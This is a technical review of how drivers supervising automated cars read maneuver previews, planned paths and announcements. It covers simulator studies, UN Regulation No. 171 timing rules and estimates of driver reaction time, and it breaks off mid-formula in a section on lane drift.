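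Another simulator study suggests that six seconds can be short. In *Should I stay or Should I go?* (Pichen, Figalová and Baumann, 2022), 27 people with an average age of 25 rode in a Level 4 car on a two-lane rural road with oncoming traffic. The car came up behind a van and offered to overtake it from 45 meters away. The rider could approve the offer, ignore it, or first move the car sideways within its lane to see past the van.

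In half of the trials, the riders used a 17-inch touchscreen in the center console, with a slider for moving sideways and a button for approving. In the other half, they moved the car with the steering wheel and approved with the turn signal. Approval took an average of 14.3 seconds with the touchscreen and 6.9 seconds with the wheel and turn signal. Between the offer and the start of the overtake, they looked at the oncoming road 77% of the time with the touchscreen and 97% of the time with the wheel and turn signal.

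These times include the sideways moves, which riders made in 83% of trials, so they do not measure how long it takes to find and press a button. The riders were also judging a gap in oncoming traffic, which is harder than joining a faster lane. Still, even with the quicker controls, the average rider needed longer than the veto design in Japan allowed. A fixed veto window that suits an easy highway lane change may be far too short on a rural road.

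Riders accepted 97.7% of the offers, and five of the overtakes they approved ended in a collision or forced an oncoming vehicle to brake. Overall, 19 of the 27 riders preferred the steering wheel and turn signal, but 15 preferred the touchscreen for the approval itself, some because the turn signal already has another meaning. That objection also applies to production cars, where flicking the stalk to approve a proposal is the same movement that commands a lane change.

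### What UN rules require a car to announce

UN Regulation No. 79, the older UN rule on steering, has covered lane changes commanded by the driver since amendments in 2018. The driver starts the procedure with, for example, the turn signal, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The car then had to begin the lane change within five seconds. In early 2019 the carmakers' association OICA proposed requiring two driver actions, with up to seven seconds for the second. The Dutch expert objected to the longer time, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Both limits prevent the car from acting on an old command, but they don't guarantee the driver any minimum notice.

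An amendment to Regulation No. 79, reprinted by the automotive information service MarkLines, excluded several categories of automated steering until regulators wrote provisions for them. These included lane changes that the car proposes or starts itself. Regulation No. 171 addressed those cases. It also stopped limiting lane-changing systems to motorways, according to *New UN regulation paves the way*, an article from the European transport-technology partnership ERTICO.

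The original text of Regulation No. 171 distinguishes between maneuvers the driver initiates, maneuvers the driver confirms, and maneuvers the driver leaves to the system. For a driver-confirmed maneuver, the car must show the proposal visually and give the driver enough time to confirm it. If the driver does not respond, the car must not start the maneuver. The text doesn't specify how many seconds the driver must get, but the manufacturer has to explain the timing to the authority that approves the car.

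Under the original text, the car should, "where possible", inform the driver at least three seconds before a system-initiated maneuver, but the sections meant to hold the detailed rules for such maneuvers were still blank. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the countries applying the regulation later adopted a supplement to remove references to system-initiated maneuvers, because they could mislead readers into thinking that the rules already allowed them. The supplement may therefore have removed the three-second line.

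Under a separate rule, the car must normally use its turn signal for at least three seconds before it starts to move sideways, although it may signal for less time where national traffic rules permit and other road users still get enough notice. The rule is meant for people outside the car, but the driver can usually see or hear the signal too. If the system cancels a lane change, it must tell the driver with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Otherwise, a driver who has just checked the mirror might keep waiting for the lane change.

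Amendments to the regulation became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a notice from the United Nations (2025). The amended text, which the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) published in Spanish that day, requires the car to give the driver enough time to reject an announced maneuver, using a control that is easy to reach, or to take over. If the driver rejects a maneuver, the car may not start it again unless the circumstances change or a collision is imminent. The car also may not start a maneuver within seven seconds of asking the driver to look back at the road.

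For driver-confirmed maneuvers, the same text addresses the problem that Muslim and colleagues found. Even after the driver confirms, the system should aim not to start the maneuver unless it has detected that the driver looked where the maneuver requires. A car that applied this condition strictly would have delayed the maneuver for the 11 drivers who approved it without checking the mirror, at least until they looked.

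The original text also makes it harder to rely on the cluster, because looking at the dashboard or instrument panel does not count as having eyes on the driving task. Above 10 km/h, the car must prompt drivers to return their eyes to it after at most five seconds of looking away. Under the 2025 wording, a driver who spent that long reading a lane-change announcement on the cluster would trigger a prompt that blocks the lane change. An announcement therefore has to be readable in a glance or two.

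In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules that let driver-assistance systems start maneuvers such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, with hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel on other roads. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that a camera can tell where a driver is looking but not whether the driver is thinking about the road. Norway's representative feared that the changes would bring these systems too close to automated driving, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The new version passed in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). A separate May 2026 proposal to amend the paragraph on how long drivers get to confirm a maneuver is under review, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026).

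The standard that NHTSA proposed in its Tesla investigation in the United States also covers the timing of announcements, but NHTSA is applying it to cars already on the road. Under Regulation No. 171, the approving authority examines the timing before the manufacturer sells the car. ETSC sees an advantage in the American system because manufacturers must report crashes to one central authority that can order recalls. Regulation No. 171 requires manufacturers to report serious crashes to the authority that approved the car, but the European Union has no central agency to investigate them.

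### Braking

The experiments by Muslim and colleagues and by Pichen and colleagues tested lane changes and overtaking, so their evidence on announcements mainly concerns lateral maneuvers. In the Japanese experiment, the car also slowed from 60 to 20 km/h while the screen displayed a message about the slow traffic. But all four designs included that message, so the experiment can't show whether it helped drivers.

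The original Regulation No. 171 covers braking in much less detail than lane changes. Its list of other maneuvers includes turns, roundabouts, passing an obstruction and parking, but not slowing down for a car ahead. It does require the car's messages to help the driver understand the system's planned control actions, which would cover braking in a general way.

When the speed limit changes, the car must alert the driver with a sound or vibration, which the driver may turn off permanently. Manufacturers may also let the driver confirm or reject a change in the system's maximum speed before it takes effect. A driver who knows that the software has misread a sign could then stop the car from slowing down on an open motorway.

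The blue arrows on Tesla's cluster appear only as the car slows. How much an earlier notice would help depends on how hard the car normally brakes.

A car that approaches a queue at 50 km/h and normally brakes at 3 meters per second squared has to start braking about 32 meters before the queue. A driver who needs one second to react and can then brake at 6 meters per second squared needs about 30 meters to stop. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake therefore has only about two meters to spare, or less than two-tenths of a second. If the car normally brakes more gently, at 2 meters per second squared, it starts 48 meters away, and the driver has about 1.3 seconds to notice that it hasn't begun braking.

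A stop marker that normally appears two seconds before braking would add those two seconds in either case, if the driver expects it and notices when it is missing.

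## Whether drivers read the display in time to anticipate a maneuver

A preview helps only if, before the maneuver begins, the driver notices that the screen has changed, looks down at it, works out what it means, looks back up, and checks whether the road allows the maneuver. Each step takes time, and a driver can fail at any of them.

If the cluster shows a lane change three seconds before the car starts to move sideways, the driver has about 4.5 seconds before the car reaches the lane line. A glance at the screen might take one second, and a mirror check at least two, as in the experiment by Muslim and colleagues. That leaves at most 1.5 seconds to notice the message, decide and turn the wheel.

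If the announcement makes no sound, the driver may not notice it until all of this time has passed. A driver who glances at the cluster every five seconds will take 2.5 seconds on average to see it, and in 40% of cases will not look until the car has begun the maneuver. A change in a planned path that is always on the screen is even harder to notice, because the line only changes shape, and the driver has to be looking at it or catch the movement in peripheral vision.

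### Cues at the edge of vision

A cue that people can see without looking directly at it would save the time spent looking down. *Visualizing Driving Maneuvers Through Peripheral Displays* (2025), a laboratory study partly funded by the car-lighting supplier HELLA, tested such cues with 34 people in an aluminum frame the size of a van's cabin. The participants acted as passengers, some facing forward and some backward.

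The researchers compared three displays. A conventional 13-inch screen showed video filmed through a car's windshield, with arrows for the current maneuver. The second display used LED strips along the sides of the frame, and the third used larger LED panels on parts of the sides, ceiling and floor. The lights on both LED displays moved faster as the car sped up and changed from cyan toward red as it steered harder. The researchers added the color after people in preliminary tests did not reliably pick up the steering from the lights' movement and pulsing.

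Participants moved a joystick to match the car's speed and steering. In half of the runs they also solved simple sums on a tablet.

| Display | Average joystick error (1 = full push in one direction) | Sums solved in 330 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | not measured | 160 |
| LED panels | 0.315 | 144 |
| LED strips | 0.299 | 141 |
| Video with arrows | 0.355 | 120 |

People followed the car's movements more accurately with either the LED strips or the LED panels than with the screen, even when they had no sums to do and could watch the screen the whole time. They also did a quarter fewer sums with the screen, compared with 10% fewer with the panels and 12% fewer with the strips. The strips and panels did not differ significantly.

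Some of that distraction must come from working the joystick, which participants had no reason to do in the run without a display. They also had to follow every change in speed and steering for five and a half minutes, whereas a driver reading a lane-change arrow looks at it once or twice. A single preview would therefore distract drivers much less than these figures suggest. Participants did not take in the LED cues entirely through peripheral vision, since ten of them spent less than 70% of their looking time on the tablet in at least one LED run.

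All three displays showed what the car was doing at that moment, so the study measured whether people perceived a maneuver, not whether they anticipated one. Lights that move and change color can show that the car is turning, but they could not easily show which of two lanes it is heading for. But they could prompt a driver to look at a screen that shows the lane.

### What a glance at the cluster costs

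The best evidence about a real head-down display comes from a University of Leeds study, *The effect of information from dash-based human-machine interfaces on drivers' gaze patterns* (Gonçalves, Louw and colleagues, 2022), which put 30 drivers in a moving simulator. The car drove itself at Level 3 but could not change lanes. When it came up behind a slower vehicle and began to brake, the driver had to stop playing a game on a touchscreen, take control and overtake manually.

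Each driver completed one drive with a blank cluster, one with a cluster that showed only the automation's status, and one with a cluster that also showed nearby vehicles and, when it was safe to change lanes, a green arrow.

With the arrow, drivers looked less at the road ahead and more at the area around the cluster during the three seconds before they steered. They did not decide any faster. Their decision time depended on the traffic, averaging 1.83 seconds when the nearest car in the next lane was 100 meters away and 3.09 seconds when it was 15 meters away. The display did not significantly change how much they looked toward the right-hand lane and mirror. Drivers apparently read the arrow and then checked the lane for themselves, as a supervising driver should, so the glance at the cluster did not replace any of that check.

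The arrow gave drivers little new information, though. It was always green during the drives, and drivers saw the version warning of an unsafe lane change only in the briefing. The arrow also advised drivers about their own lane change, which they already expected to make. A preview of the car's lane change would give them new information, which might be worth a glance.

Automated steering also changed where drivers looked during parallel parking in *Changes in driver glance behavior when using a system that automates steering* (Kidd, Reimer and colleagues, 2018). Drivers looked more at the instrument cluster, which showed information from the system, and spent less time looking at the parking space than when they steered themselves. The same habit would be more dangerous on a motorway, where a car travels much farther during a glance.

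Showing the message closer to the driver's view of the road may help a little. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) compared takeover requests on head-up and head-down displays with 29 participants who were busy with other tasks. The correlation coefficient used to measure how well they kept their lane position was 0.2 higher with the head-up display. The study measured steering after a takeover request, so it is only indirect evidence of how drivers would read a preview.

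### Symbols that drivers do not understand

A driver who looks at the right moment may still misread the screen. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by car insurers, tested this with the cluster of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class. Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface*, showed 80 people videos, filmed from the driver's point of view, of the supervised automation working. Half saw a simple cluster layout and half a complex one. Half of all participants also got an introduction to the display beforehand. After each video, the researchers asked participants what had happened.

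The training helped people recognize when lane centering was temporarily inactive and understand why. It did not help them recognize when adaptive cruise control had changed the car's speed or detected a vehicle ahead, or when the system had at first failed to detect a vehicle. Layout made no difference to any of these either. People answered more accurately when they relied on the parts of the display that held the relevant information.

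Mueller and colleagues conclude that basic training helps people detect notifications that may require them to act, but not displays of persistent status information. A planned path is always on the screen, so it is more like persistent status information. The failures also involved speed and the vehicle ahead, which a driver must track to anticipate braking. The participants expected questions and had no car to control. Drivers in traffic have less reason to study the cluster and might do worse.

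However, the Mercedes symbols showed status and detection. A drawn path may be easier to understand, as Spießl's forward-view ribbon was for most of his test drivers. The institute's result is still a reason to test whether drivers understand a path shown on the cluster.

### Better choices without faster reactions

A display can improve what drivers do without making them start any sooner. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Stanton, Eriksson and colleagues describe a driver resuming control from automation as shifting attention back to the road, scanning the traffic and deciding what to do, moving hands and feet to the controls, and then steering or braking. They expected a display to help with the decision but not the first movement, which they regard as nearly automatic.

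One study tested augmented-reality displays, drawn over the road scene, with 25 drivers in a fixed simulator. The drivers' average age was about 26. The car drove itself at 110 km/h while the driver played a game on a tablet. When the car was 12 seconds from hitting a slow vehicle, the seat vibrated to signal that the driver should take over.

A group of faster cars was approaching in the left lane. In half of the cases it was about 165 meters behind, which gave the driver roughly 15 seconds to overtake before it arrived. In the other half it was about 50 meters behind, and the driver had to brake and let it pass.

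Each driver tried four versions. One gave only the vibration, and another added a blue sphere around the slow vehicle. The "carpet" version drew a green strip in the left lane when that lane was free and a red barrier along the lane line when it was not. (This differs from Spießl's Magic Carpet, which showed the car's own path.) The last version drew a green arrow pointing left or a red one pointing backward.

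| Display | Waited for the fast cars when necessary | Overtook in time when the lane was free | Median time to change lanes when it was free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration only | 77.3% | 96.0% | 6.97 s |
| Sphere | 78.7% | 86.7% | 6.65 s |
| Carpet | 85.3% | 100% | 5.54 s |
| Arrow | 84.0% | 100% | 5.54 s |

The displays did not significantly change how soon drivers looked up or put a hand on the wheel. The median time to look at the windshield was between 1.4 and 1.6 seconds in every version. But with the carpet or arrow, drivers chose correctly more often and completed the lane change about 1.4 seconds sooner than with the vibration alone. The improvement in waiting is modest, at eight percentage points, or about six cases out of 75.

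The sphere drew attention to the hazard but didn't help drivers decide how to respond. When the left lane was free, drivers braked unnecessarily in a third of cases with the sphere and in 12% with the vibration alone. A cluster that only highlights a vehicle might similarly leave drivers guessing whether their own car will brake or go around it.

The arrow may also have led drivers to check their surroundings less. About 70 meters after the request, when they needed to brake, drivers with the arrow turned their heads to the side less than they did with the vibration alone. The researchers suggest that drivers may have needed fewer checks, or may have fixed on the arrow and neglected the rest of the scene (attentional tunneling). Every arrow in the experiment was correct, so checking less had no bad consequences.

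The augmented-reality arrow shortened the time to change lanes, but the Leeds dashboard arrow did not shorten decision time. One possible reason is that the Leeds drivers had to look down to see theirs. The urgency also differed, since the Leeds drivers could safely stay behind the slower vehicle indefinitely. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to show the same arrow in both places in the same situation.

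### Looking back at the road

To judge a preview, the driver must look where the car plans to go, and supervising drivers tend to look there anyway. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2021) found this in drivers whose car was steering itself (*Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving*). People driving manually mostly look about two seconds ahead along their intended path (Illgner, Miličić and Baumann, *Supporting appropriate gaze and braking behavior during maneuver confirmation*).

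Illgner and colleagues studied 124 BMW employees in a moving simulator with Level 2 automation and recorded the eye movements of 54. The car approached roundabouts, traffic lights and junctions where it had to give way. Drivers shifted their gaze to the path the car would take when they meant to continue, but looked away from that path toward possible hazards when the car tried to continue and they did not want it to.

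The cluster in this study was a panoramic display along the bottom of the windshield. It showed speed, the right-of-way rule and prompts to confirm a maneuver, but no planned path. Drivers worked out from the road where the car would go, which is easy at a roundabout when they know the route. A drawn path would be more useful where the car could take several paths, such as on a four-lane motorway.

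These eye movements suggest that a good preview should send the driver's eyes to the right part of the road. For a path shown on a head-down display, researchers could measure how long drivers take to find that place after reading the cluster. They would need a more precise eye tracker than this one, which had an average error of 5 degrees, or about 1.7 meters on the road 20 meters ahead.

### Acting before the event

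*In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles* describes a University of Toronto experiment by He, Kanaan and Donmez that recorded what drivers did with their hands and feet. It tested 24 novice and 24 experienced drivers in a fixed simulator. The drivers had to supervise a car with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. They could also play a phrase-matching game on a touchscreen, and a small bonus encouraged them to do so while putting safety first.

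Each driver met eight situations that an attentive person could anticipate. In one, a line of vehicles on a country road came up behind a slow tractor and braked one after another, ending with the vehicle directly ahead of the driver. The automation could handle four of the situations, but in the other four it could not brake hard enough, and the driver had to intervene to avoid a collision.

Sixteen drivers used each of three displays, all on the windshield:

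- Baseline: marks on the road showed only that the automation was on.
- Capability display: up to four bars on the road showed how hard the vehicle ahead could brake before the automation would need help. If it did need help, the bars turned red, a brake icon appeared and the car beeped.
- Traffic display: this had everything in the capability display, plus a small diagram in the bottom right corner of the windshield. The diagram showed the vehicles involved in a developing conflict and the paths they might take.

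Three raters watched videos of the drivers and the road. They judged whether each driver acted before the event, for instance by braking or lowering the set speed, or at least prepared by moving a foot toward the pedals or a hand toward the wheel.

No driver with the capability display acted early in any of the 128 situations. When preparation was counted as well as action, the odds of anticipating were 3.8 times as high with the baseline as with the capability display, and 2.6 times as high with the traffic display as with the baseline. The traffic display's gain over the baseline came from preparation, because it did not significantly increase early action.

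Drivers with the capability display were slower to look at the signs of trouble on the road, spent less time looking at them, and spent the most time on the touchscreen after those signs appeared. Some moved a foot or hand into position but still waited for the beep. He and colleagues infer that drivers relied on the automation for part of the monitoring. Waiting for the beep was reasonable because it never failed in the experiment, but it came only when the brake lights of the vehicle ahead were already on or another vehicle had begun to cut in.

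The traffic display included the same beep, but drivers did not wait for it in the same way. Once signs of trouble appeared, they looked at the touchscreen less than either of the other groups did. They looked at those signs no sooner and no longer than the baseline group did, so the diagram seems to have helped them understand what they saw more than it helped them notice it.

The safety measure was the smallest gap to the vehicle ahead during the event, divided by the car's speed. When drivers had to intervene, this time gap was longest with the traffic display, shorter with the capability display and shortest with the baseline. The capability display could reduce anticipation and still produce longer gaps than the baseline because the beep reached drivers who were looking elsewhere. When the automation could cope by itself, the capability display produced the shortest gaps.

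Experienced drivers benefited most from the traffic display and kept longer gaps with it than novices did. The raters did not know how experienced each driver was, but the video of the road may have shown them which display the driver had, which could have influenced their judgments of small foot and hand movements.

None of the three displays showed the car's own planned path. The bars showed the limits of the automation, and the diagram showed what other vehicles might do. A planned path is similar to both because it describes the automation and shows what will happen next. A path that ended short of the queue ahead could help a driver prepare, or lead the driver to leave the braking to the car.

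How far ahead the display shows the path also affects whether drivers can anticipate a maneuver. In Toronto, the signs of trouble appeared about 10 seconds before the event in the cut-in situation and nearly 37 seconds before it in the tractor situation. A display showing only the next three seconds of the path would not have shown the event for most of that time.

A spoken cue can also make drivers look less at the road. Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, had 30 people play a letter-finding game for points while a simulated car drove at 70 mph (113 km/h). The car was silent in one drive, announced stopped vehicles ahead in another, and in a third also announced whether the driver needed to take over. Drivers looked at the road 18% of the time when the car was silent and about 12%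 of the time with either kind of announcement.

Drivers also changed lanes later when they got the extra instruction, at an average of 85 meters from the stopped vehicle, compared with 130 meters when they heard only that it was there. At that speed, the difference is about 1.4 seconds. Neither distance differed significantly from the 97 meters in the silent drive, and the points rewarded drivers for ignoring the road. Drivers supervising a car have no such incentive, but if a chime sounds before every lane change, they could still learn not to look until they hear it.

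### No measurements from real roads

No on-road study appears to have measured how often or for how long drivers look at a planned path or maneuver preview. The closest study, *Visual Attention Patterns in Automated and Manual Lane Change Maneuvers* (Noonan, Gershon and colleagues, 2023), covers 2,473 motorway lane changes by Tesla drivers in everyday use. The driver steered in some of them, and the car steered in the others after the driver prompted it. Drivers looked at the adjacent lane and over their shoulder more when they were steering, both before and during the lane change.

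This suggests that drivers may be skipping the last step, checking the road, when the car changes lanes itself. But Noonan and colleagues compared manual with automated lane changes, not cars with and without a preview. The difference could come from the automation, from anything on the screen, or from drivers choosing easier moments to use the feature.

Carmakers already have the means to measure whether drivers read the display in time. *On the Forces of Driver Distraction* (2023) used data sent over the air from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars. A camera in the instrument cluster tracked the driver's eyes, and the cars also recorded touchscreen use, speed, steering and whether the automation was on. That research was about the touchscreen, but the same equipment could record when a lane-change notice appears, whether the driver looks at it, and whether the driver then checks the mirror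 before the car changes lanes. To learn what the notice adds, the carmaker would have to switch it off in some of the cars.

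## Which driving errors appear in the planned path

A driver who reads the display in time can catch only the errors it shows. Some errors visibly distort the planned path, others leave it looking correct, and a few appear too briefly for anyone to react.

Records of driver takeovers give a rough idea of what goes wrong. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, collected these records from production cars driving under supervision in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Navigation accounted for 35.8% of the problems, lane changes for 33.5% and avoiding obstacles for 22.3%. The rest involved braking, traffic signals and other causes. These shares count only problems that led to a takeover, so they leave out errors that nobody noticed.

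### Five kinds of error

If the software misses an object, it plans as though the space were empty, and the path runs through the object. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a car did not steer far enough around a sanitation worker who was entering its path. The driver sees a path that passes too close to the person, whether the software missed them or misjudged the gap.

If the software misreads the lane lines, the planned path leaves the lane. At roadworks, for example, old white lines may remain beside the temporary yellow ones. Software that follows the white lines will plan a path across the yellow ones and toward the barriers.

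A wrong route or lane choice is harder to spot because the path is still smooth and safe. Only a driver who knows the route or compares the path with the navigation would notice. Another of Ren and colleagues' cars missed a right turn on its navigation route. This can happen when a driving model barely responds to the navigation command. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models on turns in simulators built from recorded drives. At T-junctions, switching the command from left to right moved the end of one model's planned path by less than one degree.

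A car can also execute a correct plan badly. On an icy exit ramp, the planned path may follow the bend while the car slides wide. The driver will probably feel the slide before seeing it on the screen. If each new plan starts from the car's current position, the path soon looks normal again. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) notes that a plan can closely match a human's drive and still be hard to follow for the controller, the software that turns the plan into steering and braking. When Gao and colleagues gave one driving model a different type of controller without changing the model itself, it completed half as many turns in one simulator.

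The last kind of error is a late change to a path that had been right. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Gating Before Commitment*, studied a video of a crash on a two-lane rural road, which its uploader described as a Tesla Model 3 running version 13.2.8 of Full Self-Driving. After an oncoming pickup passed, the car crossed the center line, left the road and rolled over. Xu and Sankar had no access to Tesla's planner, so they replayed the video with a substitute. The passing pickup disturbed the lane readings for a few frames. The drift began 167 milliseconds after the pickup had passed, and the car left its part of the road within 400 milliseconds. The categories overlap in this example, since a misread lane caused the late change.

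### What the driver can see that the software can't

Software can check a planned path against its own record of the lanes and objects around the car. If that record is wrong, a faulty path may pass the check because the software planned it from the same record. For example, if the software has missed a truck parked across the lane, it finds the road along the path empty and gives no warning.

A preview can expose a silent failure because the driver can compare the car's planned path with what they see through the windshield. If the path runs into a truck, the driver can see that the truck is in the way. Without the preview, the driver would still see the truck but might assume that the car was about to stop.

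Drivers can spot these errors only if they compare the path with the real road. The cluster usually draws the road from the same data the planner uses, so it repeats any errors in that data. If the software misses a truck, the cluster leaves it out and shows the path running down an empty lane. If the software misreads the lane lines, the cluster draws the lane in the wrong place, with the path centered in it. A driver who looks only at the screen will see nothing wrong and may even be reassured.

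A head-down screen that shows camera video, like Spießl's, avoids part of this problem. The video shows the real lane markings even if the software has misread them, so a driver can see the path crossing them without looking up.

The planned path can also conflict with the objects drawn around it. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) tested the research planner DiffusionDrive in simulated scenarios with a vehicle that was stationary, oncoming or coming from the side. The car crashed in 29% of the runs, and in 95.9% of those crashes the software had detected the other vehicle. A cluster would probably have drawn that vehicle, so a driver might have seen the conflict on the screen.

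The conflict is easier to see in some scenarios than in others. A path that runs through a stationary car without any sign of stopping is fairly easy to recognize. But half of the runs with a vehicle coming from the side ended in a crash, and in these the path leads to a place the other car has not reached yet, so a cluster that draws only that car's current position would show a clear path. Seyam and colleagues also counted a vehicle as detected if the software found it at least half of the time at distances of 5 to 35 meters, so a detected vehicle could still have flickered on and off the screen.

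Gao and colleagues found a different mismatch in the UniAD model. Its last planning step moves points of the path away from places where the model predicts other traffic, but doesn't use the model's map of where the car can drive. When this step moved a point by more than a meter, it took the path off the drivable area in 4.6% of cases and brought it back in 0.6%. A cluster that drew both the path and the map would then show the path leaving the road.

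### How much time the preview leaves

Suppose a display has a preview horizon of three seconds, and a wrong maneuver appears at the far end of the path as soon as it comes within that horizon. The driver glances at the screen every four seconds, so on average two seconds pass before the driver sees the change. Recognizing the error and starting to act takes another second. The average time left is then:

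time left = preview horizon − half the time between glances − time to recognize and act

That is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 seconds with a three-second horizon and two seconds with a five-second horizon. These are averages, and the actual time varies widely because the wrong path may appear just before a glance or just after one.

| Preview horizon | Glance comes at once | Average | Glance comes 4 s later |
|---|---|---|---|
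| 3 s | 2 s left | 0 s | 2 s too late |
| 4 s | 3 s left | 1 s left | 1 s too late |
| 5 s | 4 s left | 2 s left | 0 s |
| 6 s | 5 s left | 3 s left | 1 s left |

This driver therefore needs a horizon of at least five seconds to always have time to act before the wrong maneuver begins. Even then, the driver may not be able to avoid a crash. At 20 meters per second (72 km/h), a driver with two seconds left has 40 meters and needs 33 to stop when braking at 6 meters per second squared. At 30 meters per second, the same driver has 60 meters but needs 75.

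The glance interval and the one-second reaction are assumptions, and probably optimistic. The driver has to notice the error at the first glance, even though it appears at the far end of the path, where the picture is hardest to read. Glancing every two seconds would gain a second on average, but if each glance lasts a second, the driver would spend half the time looking at the screen instead of a quarter.

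A longer horizon is technically possible, since the planner in Ren and colleagues' cars produces a new six-second path ten times a second. But the far end of a plan is the most likely to change, so a driver who sees a wrong maneuver six seconds away can't be sure the car will still attempt it.

### How long wrong plans last

The time budget also holds only if the wrong path stays on the screen until the car drives it. If the software corrects the path first, the driver doesn't need to act. If the path appears only one second before the maneuver, the average driver in the example reacts two seconds too late. No study of production cars appears to have measured how long wrong plans last, but research on driving models gives some indications.

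The most direct test is Gao and colleagues' *LaWanle*, published in November 2026. The simulators let a model drive by itself and rendered each new camera view from the car's current position. For half a second inside a junction, the researchers replaced the model's plan with a wrong one, in which the car's position two seconds ahead was 1.8 meters too far toward the inside of the turn. They then gave control back to the model. They used only turns that the model normally completed.

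One model, called garage, then failed 6 of 16 turns, and a version of openpilot's driving model that the researchers had retrained to make turns failed 11 of 27. A third model failed none of 44 turns, but it failed nine when the wrong plan pointed toward the outside instead. With a smaller error of 0.6 meters, garage failed 1 of 17 turns and the openpilot version failed 2 of 27.

By the end of the half second, the car was at most 10 centimeters out of place but turned by 3 to 6 degrees. For garage and the openpilot version, none of the first plans after the models regained control steered back. A driver would therefore have seen an obviously wrong path for half a second, then a path that looked much more normal but did not correct the car's direction. Someone who glances at the screen every four seconds has about a one-in-eight chance of starting a glance during that half second.

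Some errors in the planned path are too small for a driver to notice. Gao and colleagues took 71 turns that the models had failed on their own and rotated each plan to correct the car's direction, by a median of 0.7 degrees in one simulator and 1.8 in another. With the correction, 36 of the turns succeeded. At 15 meters, 0.7 degrees is a sideways error of about 18 centimeters. On a cluster that fits 25 meters of road into 100 millimeters, that is 0.7 millimeters, which nobody would notice in a glance. Each plan is almost right, but the car gradually turns too far or too little.

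Other errors probably last longer. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained simple classifiers to read from a driving model's internal activity where it expected nearby vehicles to go. Before simulated collisions, the signal for the area close to the car became clear only in the last second. The model may therefore have planned for most of the approach without properly accounting for the other vehicle, and a driver could have had several seconds to notice. But the study did not examine a path that a driver could see.

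Ren and colleagues' takeover data also suggest that the better maneuver may often have been available a second or more before the driver acted. They retrained a driving model partly on drivers' corrections, with the start of each correction moved earlier. With shifts of up to 2.5 seconds, the model succeeded in 81.5% of simulated scenarios, compared with 75.3% when the only shift was half a second. Because the experiment tested a model, it can't show that a person would have recognized the need that early.

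Late changes will not necessarily become rarer as planners improve. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), additional training in simulated scenes raised a planner's overall score on difficult scenes from 50.8 to 56.1, but its score for consistency between successive plans fell from 70.6 to 32.3 in the simulated continuations of those scenes. Developers can improve consistency if they aim for it, since *MomADv2* (2026) made successive plans 6.6% more consistent than those of Song and colleagues' planner.

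### Misses and false interventions

A supervising driver has to decide how odd a path must look before intervening. A driver who reacts to every slight bend will miss few errors but will often interrupt a car that was driving correctly, and waiting for an unmistakable error has the opposite effect. A clearer display or more practice may reduce both missed errors and needless interventions, but otherwise reducing one increases the other.

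The same trade-off applies to automatic monitors, where researchers can measure it more easily. Xu and Sankar's system checks whether the car's planned maneuver fits what nearby vehicles seem to be doing. On recorded traffic, it flagged 63% of conflicts but also 35% of harmless encounters. A stricter version flagged only 9% of harmless encounters but caught only 23% of conflicts.

In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that uses a driving model's internal activity to predict collisions and traffic violations. With false alarms limited to 5% of the time when no failure was near, or three seconds per minute, the monitor warned before about half of one driving model's failures. Warnings came about 1.4 seconds ahead on average, or 0.7 seconds if missed failures count as zero. The researchers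 set the alarm threshold on the same drives they used for testing, so a monitor in a car might do worse.

A simpler monitor, which used only changes in recent plans and controls, also detected about half of the failures. A jumping path can therefore be a useful warning sign, but not for every planner. Gao and colleagues found that the plans of a model called AutoVLA moved a lot between updates, but no more in failed turns than in successful ones. A driver who intervened whenever that path jumped would mostly interrupt good driving.

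Errors are also rare. Seyam and colleagues cite an estimate that safety-critical interactions take up less than 0.03% of driving time, or about one second per hour. If 10 of every 10,000 displayed maneuvers are wrong, a driver who stops 90% of the wrong ones and interrupts 1% of the correct ones will stop nine wrong maneuvers and interrupt about 100 correct ones. Only about 8% of those interventions are justified. After many false interventions, the driver may reasonably become more tolerant of odd paths. If the driver then interrupts only 0.1% of correct maneuvers but stops only 50% of wrong ones, they will interrupt 10 correct maneuvers and miss five wrong ones instead of one.

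Because errors are rare, it is also hard to measure how well drivers catch them. If 40 people in an experiment each see one wrong path and all of them catch it, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. Researchers can collect more data by showing each person many errors, but people who expect errors watch more closely than drivers who have gone months without one.

False interventions are also hard to count on real roads, because once a driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done. Drivers sometimes intervene when the car's plan is reasonable, and sometimes only after it has already gone wrong (Ren et al.). Logging the planned path with each takeover would help separate these cases, but someone would still have to judge whether the path was safe.

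## Catching a slow drift out of the lane

A car that misreads the lane lines can drift out of its lane without any sudden movement. The software steers toward the center of the lane it has detected, which is slightly out of position, and the error grows over several seconds. The status icon stays on, and the car follows its planned path exactly as it crosses the line. Spießl simulated this error at BMW and tested whether drivers catch it sooner when they can see the planned path. One group saw the path on a head-down screen in the center console, another saw it on a simulated augmented-reality head-up display, and a third saw no path.

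### How much warning the path can give

To make the car drift, Spießl fed false lane data to the program that steered it. The sideways error grew with the square of the distance:

offset = b·d²

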